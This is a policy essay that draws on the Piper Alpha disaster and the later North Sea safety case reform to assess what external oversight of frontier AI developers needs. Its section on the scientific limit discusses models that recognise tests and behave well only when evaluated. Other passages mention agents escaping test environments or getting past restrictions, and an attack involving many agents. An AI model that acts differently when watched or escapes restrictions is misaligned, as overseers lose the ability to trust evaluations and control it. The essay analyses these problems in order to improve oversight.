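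Rival bills will compete for attention. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Both deal more with who can stop a model than with who should inspect it. Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI, because some incoming chairs want to keep the issue in their own committees.

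States may well act first. The proposals in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) would require independent testing against state baseline standards throughout training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters, they also include a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Governor Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

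## What must exist before external oversight of AI development can work?

By 1988, Britain's offshore oil industry had safety laws, government inspectors and prosecutions, which is much of what the current AI bills would create. On 6 July that year, explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month public inquiry, whose findings Vielvoye (1990) summarised in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. Cullen concluded that a pump stopped during the night shift and workers tried to restart a second one, not knowing that a maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from its relief line. The plate fitted in the valve's place leaked. The platform used permits to work, documents meant to keep one job from endangering another. The permit system and the handover between shifts both failed that night. Occidental, the operator,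 had taken the lack of reported problems with its permits as a sign that they worked.

### What the inspectors missed

Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors missed several defects that he thought were easy to find.

He blamed this partly on a shortage of staff and poor guidance. MPs argued about the size of the shortage in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1990). Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations at the time of the disaster. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. They were probably counting different jobs at different dates, so both could be right.

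But Cullen also doubted whether this type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety. An inspector who samples equipment on a single day may find a rusty valve, but is unlikely to learn whether the night shift knows which equipment the day shift has taken apart.

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The most important was to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Scott and Bunn (2018) write in *Piper Alpha* that the department was unsuitable because of its other responsibilities for the industry, but Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety and had not based this recommendation on independence.

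Operators also had to submit a safety case for every installation, showing that the company's safety management system was adequate and that it had reduced the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) contrasted this with the rules for chemical plants on land, which only required companies to provide certain information. Barrell ran HSE's new offshore division, whose staff had to decide whether to accept each case. From the end of November 1995, operating without an accepted case was illegal.

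### Did the North Sea become safer?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published the first official assessment, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, in 1995. In 13 safety cases with enough data, planned improvements would cut the expected number of deaths by about 70%, from 4 to 1.19 a year. Three old platforms accounted for most of this reduction. The estimates came from the operators' own documents and depended on the operators carrying out the planned work. HSE also thought the new rules were only one of several causes of the reduction.

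The best statistical evidence comes from *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp. The paper studied oil and gas leaks, which can lead to explosions like the one on Piper Alpha. After allowing for the age, type, location and water depth of installations, it found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% over the period.

This evidence for the safety case is weaker than it looks. The data begin after the new rules took effect and include no comparison group. The fall is no longer statistically significant once the model includes the oil price. Acheampong and colleagues' year-by-year estimates show that leaks hardly fell until 2005, more than a decade after the rules began. The same estimates put the 2011 rate at almost five times the 1995 rate, which looks more like a data problem than a real increase.

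More recent figures are mixed too. Operators reported 61 major or significant leaks in 2008/09, the fewest since HSE took over, but 85 the following year, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks*.

Piper Alpha was the only disaster of its scale in British waters in roughly the industry's first 20 years, and there have been none in the 38 years since. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 15% chance of a gap that long. The North Sea has probably become safer, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the safety case.

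### Eight preconditions

The reform after Piper Alpha is more useful as a guide to what an oversight system needs to work. Each item in this table either failed before the disaster or was part of the reform.

| Precondition | North Sea after the reform | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A duty-holder that cannot pass on responsibility | The operator or owner of each installation | Mostly in place: the laws put the main duties on developers |
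| A regulator separate from those who promote the industry | HSE replaced the Department of Energy | Mostly missing |
| Inspectors who can challenge the company's experts | A specialist division, which had to recruit most of its staff | A few small teams |
| Agreed criteria for "safe enough" | Risk as low as reasonably practicable, plus some fixed standards | Missing |
| A right of access | Inspectors could examine installations and company audits | In the EU; assessors in the US need the developer's consent |
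| Reports of incidents and near misses | A database of leaks, including minor ones | Serious incidents only, in most cases |
| Protected speech for staff | A 1992 law protecting safety representatives | Partial |
| A credible power to stop work | No operation without an accepted safety case | In the EU for models on the market; American states have to go to court |

The first precondition is the closest to being met, but it is easy to lose. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases. If workers can believe this, managers can start to treat HSE's acceptance of a safety case as a transfer of blame. An AI law that lets developers use a clean audit as a defence in court encourages them to treat audits the same way.

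Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should also be liable for the damage if its model weights are stolen because of weak security.

Separating oversight from promotion is harder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models, is part of a ministry that tries to attract AI investment. The European AI Office both enforces the AI Act and encourages companies to use AI. Congress dealt with this problem in nuclear power in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors.

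A separate regulator can still come to serve the industry it regulates, a problem called regulatory capture. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the offshore reforms, argued in the 1990s that oil companies had in effect vetoed new safety rules even after HSE took over (*Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*). The shortage of AI experts adds to the danger. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with AI companies (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with them.

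### Are there enough inspectors?

Some of the figures below date from 2024 and 2025, and the AI bodies may have grown since.

| Body | Size | Power over developers or operators |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | None in law |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024 | None in law |
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, not all of them working on safety | Can demand information, test models and impose fines |
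| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time staff, with about $71 million pledged in six months | None |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | About 2,800 staff and over $900 million in 2025 | Licenses reactors and can shut them down |
| HSE's offshore division | 226 staff in April 1992, with £35 million planned for 1994/95 | Accepted or rejected safety cases |

The NRC is much larger, with about 30 staff for each of the 94 power reactors it oversees, though it also oversees other uses of radioactive material. Its staff include at least two inspectors who work permanently at each plant. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier AI developers, so a hundred specialists would be 20 for each developer, which is not hopeless. The institute suggests that with so few companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building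 a private assessment industry from nothing.

A more serious problem is that expertise and authority are in different places. Britain has a large technical team with no legal power over American companies. The AI Office has that power, but its similarly sized staff has many other duties. The US has most of the developers and, at least until recently, one of the smallest official budgets.

With enough money, a regulator can quickly hire some of the staff it needs. HSE's offshore division began with about 100 staff in April 1991 and more than doubled within a year, but was still well short of its target of 400. Before that, the Department of Energy had struggled to recruit safety staff and had raised their pay by 23%. An AI regulator would have to compete with employers that offer shares and much higher salaries.

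### What does "safe enough" mean?

HSE could reject a safety case because British courts had spent decades working out what "reasonably practicable" means. Barrell also insisted on some minimum standards, so that operators could not negotiate everything case by case.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework with compulsory evaluations for "severe risk". The Institute for Security and Technology found that the proposal does not define "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability all depend on the term. There are also no agreed methods for measuring loss of control. OpenAI would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop them later, together with the companies whose systems it would measure.

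Regulators can work with rough criteria for a while. They could begin by rejecting certain conditions, such as a test environment that nobody has tried to break out of, without having to state how much total risk is acceptable. This would leave the most difficult cases undecided, but not cases like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Access, reports and the power to stop

Assessors without a right of access have to take the time they are given. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra before its public release, according to NPR. It reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. According to a voluntary standard that several assessors follow, at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10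 to 14 days' notice.

Reporting needs to include events that hurt nobody. British operators and HSE recorded 4,294 leaks from 1992 to 2012, almost half of them minor, and Acheampong and colleagues relied on those records for their analysis. An equivalent record for AI would include every time an agent got past a restriction, but most current laws would not require reports of the cases that caused no harm.

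Protection for staff has to cover the people who are easiest to get rid of. In a 1991 debate (Hansard, 1991), Chris Mullin MP described contract workers who feared that if they asked about safety, their files would be marked "not required back". Wakeham asked anyone with evidence of this to send it to him, but a worker who is simply not hired again will rarely have any. The next year, Parliament made it legally unfair to dismiss safety representatives for doing that job. AI contractors, and employees who talk to a private assessor, are still in a weaker position, as the dispute over the OpenAI dismissals suggests.

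A regulator's power to stop work depends a lot on what happens if it does nothing. An offshore installation could not operate without an accepted safety case, so a slow regulator delayed the operator. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would then lose its chance to influence the release, so companies would have little reason to help it finish on time.

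By November 1995, HSE had accepted 225 safety cases and refused none, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). It accepted many of them only after operators promised improvements. By March 1995, HSE had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before acceptance and 575 that might have prevented it. The threat of refusal seems to have worked, though the lack of refusals may also mean that HSE set easy terms.

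### The scientific limit

If an auditor had checked whether every permit on Piper Alpha reached the night shift, the result would have been good evidence about the platform's safety, because engineers know what happens when someone starts a pump without its safety valve. An AI auditor can also confirm that a developer ran its tests, answered its alerts and paused when its rules required it to. But nobody knows how well the tests predict what a model will do outside them, so the developer could follow every procedure and still have a dangerous model.

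Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results generalize much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results are less accurate for many agents working together than for a single model, because groups of agents have more sources of variation. This is a problem for oversight because about 1,200 agents took part in the events behind the Hugging Face attack.

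Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. If a model passes 300 realistic tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well whenever it does, only about 30 tests measure its normal behaviour, and the testers can only rule out a failure rate above about 10%. In practice, they do not know how many tests the model recognised, so they cannot correct for it.

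Testing is still worth doing because a failure is informative even when a pass is not. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But auditors should give more weight to facts that a model cannot change by behaving well, such as whether a test environment has a working route to the internet and who can restart a run after an alert.

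### Three objections

The first objection is that early rules could lock in bad practice. Cullen himself thought many offshore regulations were too restrictive because they dictated solutions, and that companies could end up putting compliance ahead of safety. A law that required a particular AI test would carry the same risk.

Cullen recommended setting goals in most areas and letting operators choose how to meet them, with detailed rules where needed. This suits AI fairly well, because a duty such as investigating every escape from a test environment still applies when models and tests change. However, goals take more expertise to enforce than detailed rules, so a country with fewer expert inspectors will have to rely more on simple duties that anyone can check.

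Courts can also stop an industry's habits from becoming the legal standard. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. Kierans and colleagues use the case to show that common practice is no defence if it is unreasonable.

Oversight may also give false assurance. Piper Alpha had passed through a government inspection the month before it exploded. Of the offshore workers surveyed in the 1990s, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. Almost a quarter believed a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, so some of that confidence came from people who didn't know what the document was. The public would probably understand an AI audit even less.

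The danger is also greater inside a company. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. A developer that has passed an audit may likewise stop looking for problems the auditor did not ask about.

The risk of false assurance is a good reason to limit what an audit may claim. An auditor should state how long the work took, what it left out and which changes to the model would make the audit out of date. SecureBio did some of this when it published how many days it had been given. The law could also forbid developers from describing an audited model as "certified safe". These measures would reduce false assurance but not eliminate it, because many people will read only the headline. But having no outside checks also creates false assurance, because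 the public then hears only the company's own assurances.

Finally, strict national rules may lead companies to move work abroad. The offshore rules cost companies between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Yet 15 of the 16 oil companies surveyed said the rules had benefited their overseas operations, and three large ones had applied the safety case approach worldwide. A multinational company may find it simpler to use one good system everywhere.

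That is encouraging, but North Sea oil cannot move, whereas an AI developer can rent computing power in another country and run the same training code there. Moving is still difficult, because large data centres need scarce chips and enormous amounts of electricity, and many researchers will not want to emigrate. The EU also applies its rules to any model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained. Those rules give the EU little control over models that a company only uses internally, so the objection is strongest for that work. A country can partly close the gap by imposing duties on companies based there, including for training they do abroad, but it can't stop a company from moving its headquarters. Only an agreement between the main countries would do much about that.

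### What can be built in months?

In the offshore reform, transferring staff was quicker than changing the law. Hansard (1991) records that safety staff would move to HSE on 1 April, less than five months after Cullen's report. The law protecting safety representatives took 16 months. The safety case regulations took two years to write and another three to apply fully, and Hansard (1996) records that ministers were still presenting supporting regulations to Parliament in March 1996.

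For AI, a legislature could within months create a right of access, protection for staff, a duty to report escapes and a short-term power to pause training, if it had the votes. None of these requires a new scientific method. Separating the regulator from a business ministry mainly requires reorganisation and could be almost as quick.

Expert inspectors will take longer. A government could hire a first team within a year, but the offshore division planned to take three years to quadruple its staff, even though it could recruit from an established profession. Agreed criteria will probably take longer still. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was no settled definition of a reportable incident. Tests that reliably predict a model's behaviour may need scientific advances whose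 timing nobody can predict.

The institute warns that if Congress overrides state AI laws before it builds the federal system, there could be a period in which neither works. Congress could avoid this by leaving state laws in force until CAISI has the staff, methods and legal powers to take over.
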